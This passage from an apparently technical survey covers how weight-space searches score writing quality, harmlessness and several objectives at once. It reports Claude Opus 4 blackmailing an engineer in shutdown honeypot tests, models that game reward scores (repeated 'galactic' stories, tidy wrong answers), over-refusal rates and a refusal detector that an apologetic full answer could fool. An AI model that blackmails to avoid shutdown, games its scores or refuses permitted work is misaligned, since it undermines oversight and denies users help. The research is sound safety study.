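| 58.2% | 2,500 |
| 53.9% | 11,000 |

These numbers are probably too low for a real search, because both benchmarks left out pairs on which readers were nearly evenly split. But ES averages over candidates and rounds, so random errors in individual comparisons slow the search without biasing it.

Now suppose the judge always picks the more ornate story, and readers prefer the more ornate story in 54% of pairs. This judge gets the same benchmark score. But a perturbation that makes every story more ornate would win every comparison, so the search would keep adding ornament long after readers stopped wanting more.

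The results of Ying and colleagues show signs of this second kind of error. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, about four standard errors below what random guessing would give. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges disagreed with the annotators more often than they agreed, and the average accuracy was 32%. All the judges saw the same few scripts, so the exact figure means little, but they clearly shared a preference that averaging their verdicts would not remove.

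A judge's errors can come from noise or from taste that differs from readers'. A designer can estimate each by having the judge compare the same two texts several times, with the order swapped and the instructions reworded. Verdicts that change are mostly noise, while those that stay the same but disagree with readers reflect the judge's taste.

### When a yes-or-no judge beat a reward model

Wei and colleagues compared a judge with a reward model by using each as the reward in RL. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. They trained the reward model on 7,896 pairs of greetings, which a group of language models had ranked after arguing for and against them. The judge gave each greeting a 1 or a 0. Wei and colleagues refined its instructions through a contest in which another model wrote bad greetings that were hard to detect.

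They scored the results with the two automatic systems behind the rewards and with 22 trained human raters. The automatic scores are partly circular, since each system was grading a model that had trained on its own verdicts or on those of a reward model it had taught. The human raters were employees and interns from outside the core research team, and gave these results:

| Training | Pass rate, popular occasions | Pass rate, ordinary occasions | Creativity (1–3) |
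|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 90.0% | 86.2% | 2.37 |
| Judge reward only | 95.0% | 92.4% | 2.65 |
| Supervised, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% | 2.42 |
| Supervised, then judge reward | 93.0% | 90.2% | 2.35 |

The claim that the judge is the better reward is based on the model trained with the judge alone, which ranked first. Its lead in pass rates is small. The percentages suggest 500 greetings per column, which gives each figure a standard error of about one percentage point. Its lead in creativity is larger, but the reward-model run started with supervised training and the judge-only run did not. When both runs started with supervised training, the reward model did better on all three measures. Training with the reward model alone failed to converge, so there is no matching comparison without supervised training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervised training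 limited creativity than that judges are better rewards than reward models.

The judge was also lenient. On 2,000 greetings that Wei and colleagues had labelled good or bad by how often people clicked on and copied them, it accepted 98% of the good ones and about 27% of the bad ones (the second figure is calculated from its published precision). A search could therefore find many bad greetings that the judge would accept.

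### Whose taste should count?

Skilled and ordinary readers can prefer different prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked 28 writers, nearly all from well-known American graduate writing programmes, to imitate the style of 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and examples. The writers, and 131 readers without their training, then judged pairs of passages without knowing which were machine-written. No writer judged their own work.

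The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the test, and the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. The other readers consistently preferred the AI passages, including those the experts had mostly rejected. To explain their choices, they mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

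A reward model trained on ordinary readers' choices would presumably have favoured prose that the experts disliked. Whether that counts as an error depends on whom the writing is for. The experts' reversal suggests that their first verdicts didn't come from a general prejudice against machine prose, although the texts they judged were short imitations by models from 2024.

If the aim is to write for certain readers, their taste is the target, even where it is biased. For other aims, a judge that disagrees with those readers isn't necessarily wrong. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote stories partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. But the quirks of individual readers tend to cancel out across a varied group, whereas a single judge brings the same quirk to every comparison in the search.

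Averaging readers' scores doesn't remove biases that most readers share, such as a liking for easy prose. The designer has to choose whose taste to aim for, and then test the finished model on readers with that taste who played no part in the search.

### What ROCStories measures

Gan and Isola list a benchmark result for weight search under creative writing, but the task is to put sentences in order, not to write them. They tested RandOpt and other methods on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. Their prompt gives the model a title and the five sentences in the wrong order, and asks only for a list of letters showing the correct order.

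The ROCStories score reflects whether a model can put a story's sentences in order, which requires understanding, for example, that someone buys a cake before eating it. The model writes no prose of its own, so the score doesn't measure how well it writes. ES raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 46.7% to 60.2%, and RandOpt raised it to 48.5%, but both gains are in ordering sentences. The same limit applies to Gan and Isola's finding that perturbations specialise in different tasks, because it uses ROCStories to represent creative writing.

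### A model that wrote "galactic" in every story

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model with RL, using the reward model from LitBench as the only reward. The model's reward kept rising, but its score on EQ-Bench, a separate writing benchmark judged by a language model, rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the end of training. Its stories had also converged on one theme. On 971 held-out prompts, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about.

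This problem is visible only across many stories, but the reward model scored each one separately, so it couldn't penalize a story for being set in space like the previous hundred. The exploit doesn't depend on RL, because in weight search a perturbation that set every story in space would earn the same high score from that reward model.

Baldo and colleagues countered such habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model searched 32 replies and their scores for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. It could propose a penalty only if the habit appeared in replies to at least two prompts. From then on, a judge deducted half a point for each listed habit it found in a reply. With these penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Human readers did not compare the stories, so some of this gain may reflect preferences shared by the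 language models involved.

They also tried to repair a reward model for replies to counselling patients by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the habits they had found. Accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new training run led to mostly different exploits. A designer can't expect to list all of a reward model's weaknesses in advance.

### Measuring sameness

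To detect repetition, the fitness function has to look at a candidate's replies together. One way is to compare every pair of its n stories and take the average similarity:

S = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ sim(i, j)

The sum runs over all pairs of stories i and j. To detect repeated wording, sim can be the number of distinct words that both stories contain, divided by the number that appear in either. Detecting the same plot in different words requires another measure, such as the similarity between the stories' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. S is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for the original model's stories or for human stories written for the same prompts.

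The average similarity between stories can still miss a narrow habit, such as overusing one word. If two stories each use 300 different words and share 60, their word similarity is 60/540, or 0.111. Replacing one unshared word in each with "galactic" raises it only to 0.113. A second check catches this by comparing the share of stories that contain each word and short phrase before and after the search, then listing the largest increases. Baldo and colleagues tracked habits this way and found that, in their counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

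The designer can then subtract a multiple of S from the average quality score. Suppose candidate A writes stories that average 8 out of 10 but are nearly identical, with S = 0.9, while candidate B's stories average 7.5, with S = 0.2. A wins on quality alone, but B wins by 7.3 to 7.1 if the designer deducts one point per unit of S. If the deduction is too large, the search will favour stories that are merely strange, so it is sensible to also require a minimum quality for every story. Archives that keep candidates with different styles preserve variety within a population, but they don't stop any one candidate from repeating itself.

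Weight search can use such a score directly, but greedy decoding produces only one reply per prompt, so S can only measure sameness across prompts. A user who asks for five different bedtime stories needs variety among replies to the same prompt. To score that, the designer has to sample several replies per prompt from each candidate, which brings back sampling noise.

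## How can harmlessness be scored?

A search can easily raise a harmlessness score in the wrong way, because a model that never says anything useful is harmless. Three kinds of score are common. A refusal score measures whether the model declined the request. A classifier score comes from a model trained to flag unsafe text, such as Llama Guard, which Guo and colleagues use in their adapter search. For a harm-based score, a judge assesses whether the reply would help someone do harm.

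Suppose a user asks how to steal a car with keyless entry. The table shows scores for four possible replies, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Reply | Refusal score | Classifier score | Harm-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful safe answer: outlines how such thefts happen and how owners prevent them | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blanket refusal: "I can't help with that" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer: gives instructions that work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
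| Garbled answer: agrees to help, then lists steps that make no sense | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The refusal score ranks the blanket refusal first and rates the useful answer no higher than the harmful one. The classifier score ties the useful answer with the refusal, though a real classifier might pass or fail the useful and garbled answers, since both discuss car theft. Only the harm-based score measures harm directly, but it passes every answer except the harmful one. None of the three scores ranks the useful answer above the blanket refusal.

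Garbled answers matter more in weight search than elsewhere, because random noise can damage a model, and a damaged model can seem harmless simply because it can't give useful help with a crime. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on US crime, checked for this problem in Gemma-2B, a small Google model with low harmfulness scores. Depending on the method of attack, 63% to 92% of its replies got the lowest harmfulness score, which the study counts as a refusal. The replies that got past its safeguards were detailed and structured, so the low scores came mostly from refusals rather than inability. A designer can tell the two apart by also testing each candidate on harmless tasks.

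Refusal scores also depend on how the scorer recognises a refusal. For one of its tests, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used a program that looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of a reply. The program agreed with a panel of LLM judges on 97% of a 150-prompt sample. That is good enough for measuring finished models, but a search could find candidates that open with an apology and then answer in full.

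### Why harmful prompts are not enough

If every prompt in the batch is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on all three measures. Anthropic points out in a policy note that an assistant that always replies "I can't answer that" would be harmless and completely useless. The usual remedy is to add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about killing a frozen computer program, and to count refusing them as an error, called over-refusal.

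XSTest, a widely used test set, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines the error rates for refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones, weighting each by its number of prompts. A model that refuses everything has a combined error rate of 56% (250/450), and one that answers everything has a rate of 44% (200/450).

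Weidener and colleagues matched their prompts more closely. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target. In one set, the model has to design a molecule that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning useful for both research and harm). They also wrote 15 separate prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. In May 2026 they put each prompt to 19 models five times. These are the refusal rates for five of them:

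| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Difference | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |

Over-refusal more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A test with only dual-use or harmful prompts would have shown no change, because both versions refused all of them. Kimi K2.6 refused the most overall but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use requests.

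The difference column counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on that measure but well if the 15 should-refuse prompts replace the dual-use ones. It also partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, giving some help with caveats, and a yes-or-no refusal score doesn't measure whether that help was dangerous. The results cover only biology, and some refusals may have come from filters outside the model, which changing the weights would not affect.

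More recently, the AI company Reflection reported in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that its Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

Beam's safety training used a reward of the same form. A reply passed if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or answered a harmless one. The training mix had five harmful prompts for every harmless one. If a fitness function averaged passes over that mix, a model that refused everything would score 83%, and the finished Beam would score 88%. With equal numbers of each, the scores would be 50% and 85%. Under the five-to-one mix, a model's score would also rise if it gained one point of harmful refusal but lost almost five points of harmless compliance.

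During RL with this reward, Beam's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The mix may have contributed to that fall. A later stage merged the safety-trained model with one trained for other skills, which restored most of the compliance but lost about half of the gain in refusals.

A designer can also set a limit on one score instead of mixing the two. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model's weights to make it refuse selected kinds of request, treats an edit as usable only if the edited model refuses at most 10% of benign prompts. Among the edits that meet this limit, the best is the one whose model refuses harmful prompts most often.

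### From refusing to helping safely

Over-refusal is only one way to overdo harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used RL to train a model on the choices of another language model, which picked the less harmful of two replies according to written principles. When trained for too long, the model became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added the same reassurance to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly said no, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

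Bai and colleagues saw this as a case of Goodhart's law. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, used 16 principles instead of one, and made the judge's verdicts less extreme. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. They report that the replies became better and more varied, but they judged this by reading the replies and did not measure it.

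The same paper shows how much harmlessness ratings depend on the instructions given to human raters. In earlier work, the company had asked crowd-workers only to choose the more harmless reply, which probably taught its models to be evasive. For the new comparisons, it told them that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained the problem to one that was evasive. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of an older type of model fell late in training, while a separate score, which predicted how harmful a conversation was from 0 to 4, kept improving. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which lowered its rating but did not worsen its predicted harm score.

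By 2025, OpenAI had moved from scoring refusals to scoring what the reply contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was blunter, although the answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

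Their RL reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h · s

The safety score, s, is 1 for a reply within OpenAI's policy, 0 for a serious violation, and between 0 and 1 for a borderline reply. For requests about crime, the policy's test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. The helpfulness score, h, is higher when the reply does the task, or when it offers a safe alternative and a clear explanation.

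The four replies about car theft might get these scores:

| Reply | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful safe answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blanket refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Garbled answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The useful answer now ranks first. But a reply with a safety score of 0.8 and full helpfulness would score 0.8 overall and rank above it, so the designer has to set borderline safety scores low enough that extra helpfulness can't make up for a small violation.

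Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in safety training. On 2,000 prompts related to crime, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. In automated tests, the new version was safer on dual-use requests but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about crime.

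The replies that were still unsafe tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. However, the two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

Refusal scoring is still used. Beam's reward, for example, accepts any refusal of a harmful request, however unhelpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the set of requests a model refuses the same, but changes the refusals so that they give reasons and offer alternatives.

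### Does a better test score mean a safer model?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety training carries over to situations unlike the training examples. Its tests, called honeypots, put a model in charge of a fictional task and give it an unethical way to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer, which Claude Opus 4 did up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

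The main experiments trained another model, Claude Sonnet 4, on written examples and measured how often it misbehaved across three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Some examples closely resembled the honeypots. In others, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
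|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with replies that behave well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with replies that also discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of replies, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice examples matched the best honeypot result with 1/28 of the text. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on similar honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

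This is a reason to keep prompts that resemble the final test out of the search. Otherwise, the test score can improve while behaviour elsewhere stays the same, and the designer will have no way to notice. Kutasov and colleagues do think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting past a model's safeguards, because the test then covers nearly everything the designer wants to fix.

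The quality of the replies mattered at least as much as the kind of prompt. The advice examples went through several drafts, and in the last step Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%.

ES trains a model using only scores, with no written replies to copy. A score that only checks whether a candidate resists blackmail rewards the same behaviour as the plain honeypot examples, which worked worst. Scoring a candidate's reasons might work better, but the search could then favour fluent moralising, much like the boilerplate of 2022. The results come mostly from supervised training on Claude models, so it is uncertain how far they apply to ES.

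One of their experiments used RL, which learns from scores as ES does. They kept harmful chat requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with longer and more varied background instructions. Mixing these versions with the originals made honeypot behaviour improve slightly but significantly faster. A designer could vary the setting of each prompt in the same way with little effort.

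### How many clean replies are enough?

Some harms are rare but so serious that even a few are too many. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 500 test prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

If a model gives no harmful replies to 500 test prompts, then at 95% confidence we can rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. At that rate, a million similar requests would still produce about 6,000 harmful replies. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

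| Prompts without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, several models each refused the should-refuse prompts in all 75 trials, which would put the limit at about 4%. But those trials were five repeats of 15 prompts. If repeating a prompt always gave the same result, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the limit would be 18%.

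Keeping the top scorers weakens this evidence, as it does for accuracy. If 30 candidates each fail on 0.6% of prompts and their results are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes all 500. The limit in the table therefore applies only to a test on new prompts after the search.

Greedy decoding also hides some failures. If a model would give a harmful reply to some prompt 1% of the time under random sampling, greedy decoding normally won't show it. Bai and colleagues sampled 256 replies to each of 64 prompts for their 0-to-4 score, which would reveal such a reply with 92% probability. Users can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently to leading models, and the number of attempts an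 attacker gets is one of the things that varies.

When failures are rare, the search also needs many prompts to tell candidates apart. Suppose one candidate fails on 0.5% of prompts and another on 0.25%. Each must be tested on about 3,200 prompts for the safer one to have a 95% chance of scoring better. For a population of 30, that is about 97,000 replies per round. About 70 prompts per candidate are enough if the designer instead chooses prompts that provoke failures, and the two candidates fail on 20% and 10% of them. Reflection did something similar for Beam by dropping prompts that the model already handled reliably. The failure rate on such prompts can guide the search, but it is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

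### Average or worst case?

Most harmlessness scores are averages. For example, *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) averages a learned harm score over one reply per test prompt. An average can hide a grave failure behind many good replies. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 4, and two candidates each answer 500 prompts. Candidate A gives ten mildly harmful replies, each rated 1, and candidate B gives one extremely harmful reply, rated 4. If all other replies are rated 0, A averages 0.02 and B averages 0.008, so B is scored as less harmful.

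| Candidate | Harmful replies | Average harm, 0–4 scale | Worst reply | Average harm if the gravest reply counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten rated 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | One rated 4 | 0.008 | 4 | 0.20 |

The ordinary average favours B, because the scale treats the gravest reply as only four times as bad as a mild one. Scoring by the worst reply favours A, but it ignores every other reply, so one mistaken verdict can decide a candidate's score, and candidates often tie. If every candidate has a 1% chance of a grave failure on each prompt, about 87% of them will have at least one in 200 prompts and get the same worst-case score. The score then doesn't distinguish a candidate with one grave failure from one with five.

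The last column avoids both problems by still taking an average but weighting each harm closer to its actual severity. The designer still has to choose the weights, and a judge that wrongly reports a grave harm now distorts the score more. Worst-case scoring is better suited to a final check on new prompts, where a person can read the worst replies and reject the model if any are truly dangerous.

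## How should several behaviours be scored together?

Scoring only harmlessness favours a model that refuses everything, and scoring only precision favours one that says almost nothing. Designers therefore usually score several behaviours at once and need a rule for deciding which candidates to keep.

### Five candidates, four rules

Suppose a designer scores five candidates from 0 to 100 on three behaviours and also records the average length of their replies:

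| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Accuracy | Words per reply | Weighted sum (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Weighted sum (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 66 | 320 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 68 | 180 | 70.9 | 71.2 |
| C | 55 | 95 | 70 | 40 | 71.5 | 73.5 |
| D | 65 | 72 | 66 | 190 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 88 | 60 | 67.4 | 68.4 |

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A wins with the first set of weights, but moving 0.05 of the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness makes C the winner. A complies with many harmful requests and C turns down many ordinary ones, so a small change in the weights produces a very different model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) adds that the choice of weights is often subjective.

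No choice of weights would make B win. The averages of A's and C's scores are 72.5, 77.5 and 68, which are at least as good as B's on every behaviour, so A or C always has a higher weighted sum than B. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses a second formula that can select compromises like B. In its simplest form, it takes the best score on each behaviour (here 90, 95 and 88) and picks the candidate whose largest shortfall from those scores is smallest. Here that is B, which is never more than 20 points short, while A and C are each 35 short on one behaviour.

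Minimum thresholds are another way to favour compromises. If the designer requires at least 60 for helpfulness, 70 for harmlessness and 65 for accuracy, only B and D pass. But if the harmlessness minimum were raised to 76, no candidate would pass. Early in a search, every candidate may fail, and a pass-or-fail rule would then give them all the same score, even if some came closer to passing than others.

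Pareto ranking doesn't need weights or minimums. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. B dominates D, and no candidate dominates A, B, C or E, so those four form the Pareto front.

An archive divides behaviour into regions and keeps the best candidate in each. Suppose the regions are replies of under 100 words, 100 to 250 words, and over 250 words, and we rank the candidates in each region by the first weighted sum. C then beats E, B beats D, and A is the only candidate in its region.

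| Rule | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, first weights | A |
| Weighted sum, second weights | C |
| Minimum thresholds | B, D |
| Pareto ranking | A, B, C, E |
| Archive by reply length | A, B, C |

What the archive keeps also depends on how the designer divides it into regions. With only two regions, split at 150 words, B would lose its place to A.

ES needs one number per candidate, so it can use a weighted sum of the scores or the largest shortfall on any behaviour. Pareto ranking and archives are better suited to breeding, which keeps individual candidates. In ES, a score's influence depends on how much it varies across the population as well as on its weight. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 10 points and harmlessness has 1, and the two are unrelated, then under equal weights helpfulness accounts for 99% of the variance in the sum. Standardising the scores before adding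 them avoids this.

### Easy points can hide a failure

A weighted sum can mislead a search even when every score in it is valid. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO. A reply could earn up to one point each for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.45 to 1.97, while the average accuracy score fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two points out of three, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns only one.

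Their final tests show that the average can be a poor guide. With "adaptive weights", the program kept raising the weight of any score that was low, unstable or no longer improving.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Double weight on accuracy | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 80.0% |
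| Adaptive weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 66.8% |

Of the three trained models, the one that is best at mathematics ranks last on the equal-weight average. Doubling the weight on accuracy still left the model worse at mathematics than it was before training. With those weights, a tidy wrong answer gets the same score as an untidy correct one.

Adaptive weights helped much less when the scores tended to rise together. They raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5 for open-ended replies that a reward model scored for helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

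*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes a similar failure in an agent with a five-part reward: correctness, grounding in evidence, cost, redundancy and valid actions. Around step 1,302, accuracy was falling while the other measures were still rising. When the scores are added, the agent can earn points on the other parts even if its answer is wrong. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does with helpfulness and safety, prevents this because a zero on either one makes the whole reward zero.

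### How NSGA-II chooses among the best

Pareto ranking becomes less selective as the number of scores grows, and the search then needs a tie-breaker. If 32 candidates have unrelated scores, the Pareto front contains on average about four of them when there are two scores, nine when there are three, and 20 when there are five.

NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm from 2002, first sorts the population into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the next is the Pareto front of the remaining candidates, and so on. Within a layer, it ranks candidates with few close neighbours higher, using a measure called crowding distance. To calculate a candidate's crowding distance, it sorts the layer by each score in turn, takes the gap between the candidate's two neighbours on that score, and divides it by the layer's range on that score. The crowding distance is the sum of these fractions. A candidate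 with the highest or lowest value on any score gets an infinite distance.

In the example, B's neighbours are C and A on helpfulness, E and C on harmlessness, and A and C on accuracy:

(90 − 55)/40 + (95 − 70)/35 + (70 − 66)/22 ≈ 0.88 + 0.71 + 0.18 = 1.77

A, C and E each have the top score on at least one behaviour, so their crowding distances are infinite. If there is room for only three candidates, NSGA-II drops B, the only one of the four that passed the minimum thresholds.

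The calculation also makes B look crowded on accuracy because A and C have similar accuracy, even though they behave very differently from B. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, prove that because NSGA-II treats each score separately, it needs at least exponential time to find the whole front on a simple test problem with three or more objectives. *A Mathematical Runtime Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm III (NSGA-III)* (2022) describes a successor that spreads candidates around fixed reference points instead. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) changes how the distance is calculated to fix the problem.

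Kong and colleagues use hypervolume, the volume of the score space that the kept candidates match or beat. Their search repeatedly adds the candidate that increases this volume most. In their ablation, hypervolume did slightly but consistently better than crowding distance. With the volume measured from zero, their method would pick C, then A, then E, so it would still leave out B.

### What EvoPref does

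EvoPref, Guo and colleagues' adapter search, combines NSGA-II with an archive. It evolves 32 adapters for the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct over 50 generations, scoring them on helpfulness, harmlessness (using Llama Guard 3) and honesty (using 100 TruthfulQA questions).

The archive is a grid that splits each of the three scores into ten divisions, giving 1,000 cells. A new adapter enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the occupant. All five candidates in the earlier example would land in different cells, so even D would survive. Crossover takes one parent from the population and the other from the archive. A finished archive holds 187 adapters on average. Guo and colleagues classify 34% of them as mainly helpful, 28% as mainly safe and 38% as balanced.

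The main result concerns coverage, the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy was above 60%. The table compares EvoPref with three alternatives that had the same computing budget. ORPO uses gradients to train one model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. CMA-ES maximises a sum weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and SMS-EMOA selects by hypervolume. Each figure is the median of 30 runs.

| Method | Coverage | RewardBench (preferences) | TruthfulQA | Safe replies |
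|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 70.0% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 89.7% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 88.8% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 74.8% | 52.9% | 90.7% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 75.5% | 53.3% | 91.2% |
| EvoPref, safest adapter | – | 74.8% | 54.9% | 93.8% |

Guo and colleagues then removed parts of the method. Coverage fell to 70.0% without crowding distance, so it was useful here despite the theoretical problem with three objectives. Coverage fell to 71.2% without the archive. Their special crossover mattered less, since coverage without it was 79.0%. Coverage was 75.1% with a population of 8 and 84.2% with a population of 64. But random search reached 68.8%, close to ORPO, which suggests much of the coverage doesn't depend on directed search.

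They also report a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness, apparently across the adapters in the final archives. They take this as confirmation that the two goals conflict, but selection could produce much of the correlation. When there are only two scores, ranking the members of a Pareto front by one score always reverses their ranking by the other, because any candidate that is worse on both has been removed. A third score and the archive weaken this pattern but don't eliminate it. To measure the conflict itself, a designer would have to compute the correlation across random perturbations before any selection.

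Kong and colleagues show the trade-off more clearly. They trained one adapter for helpfulness and one for safety, then evolved small networks that set how much of each adapter to use in each layer. When a user asked how to hack a computer network, the most helpful setting gave practical advice and scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. The balanced setting refused but suggested legitimate resources (0.65 and 0.74), and the safest setting refused outright (0.30 and 0.79). Moving from the balanced setting to the safest gained 0.05 in safety but lost 0.35 in helpfulness. These trade-offs depend on the prompt and would differ for a harmless question.

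### How much of EvoPref's gain is real?

Llama Guard 3 scored harmlessness during the search and also judged the 500 adversarial prompts in the final safety test. If the search exploited an error in Llama Guard 3's judgement, both scores would rise. This matters most for the safest adapter, because Guo and colleagues picked it for its harmlessness score. That adapter also beat ORPO by 91.2% to 86.4% on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The HarmBench result is better evidence because the prompts were new, but Guo and colleagues don't name a different judge for it.

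The honesty test has a similar problem, because the 817 questions in the final test include the 100 that guided the search. EvoPref's lead over ORPO was 1.8 percentage points, or about 15 questions. EvoPref could have gained the whole lead by answering 15 more of those 100 questions correctly and doing no better on the rest. Scoring the other 717 questions separately would show whether it also leads on questions the search did not use.

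The gains on the remaining quality tests were small, at half a percentage point on RewardBench and 0.04 points out of 10 (7.62 against 7.58) on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4. Guo and colleagues did no human evaluation and acknowledge that their scorers capture alignment imperfectly. They ran the search 30 times, which shows that the differences are repeatable but can't expose a scorer error shared by all the runs.

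The coverage gain is larger, but it comes from comparing a method that produces more than 100 adapters with one that produces a single model. It is unclear from the definition whether one adapter has to handle all the clusters or whether different adapters can handle different clusters. If different adapters can, any large set of models has an advantage.

A second account of EvoPref bears on this. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by the first author of the EvoPref paper, describes a search with the same name and population size but a different design:

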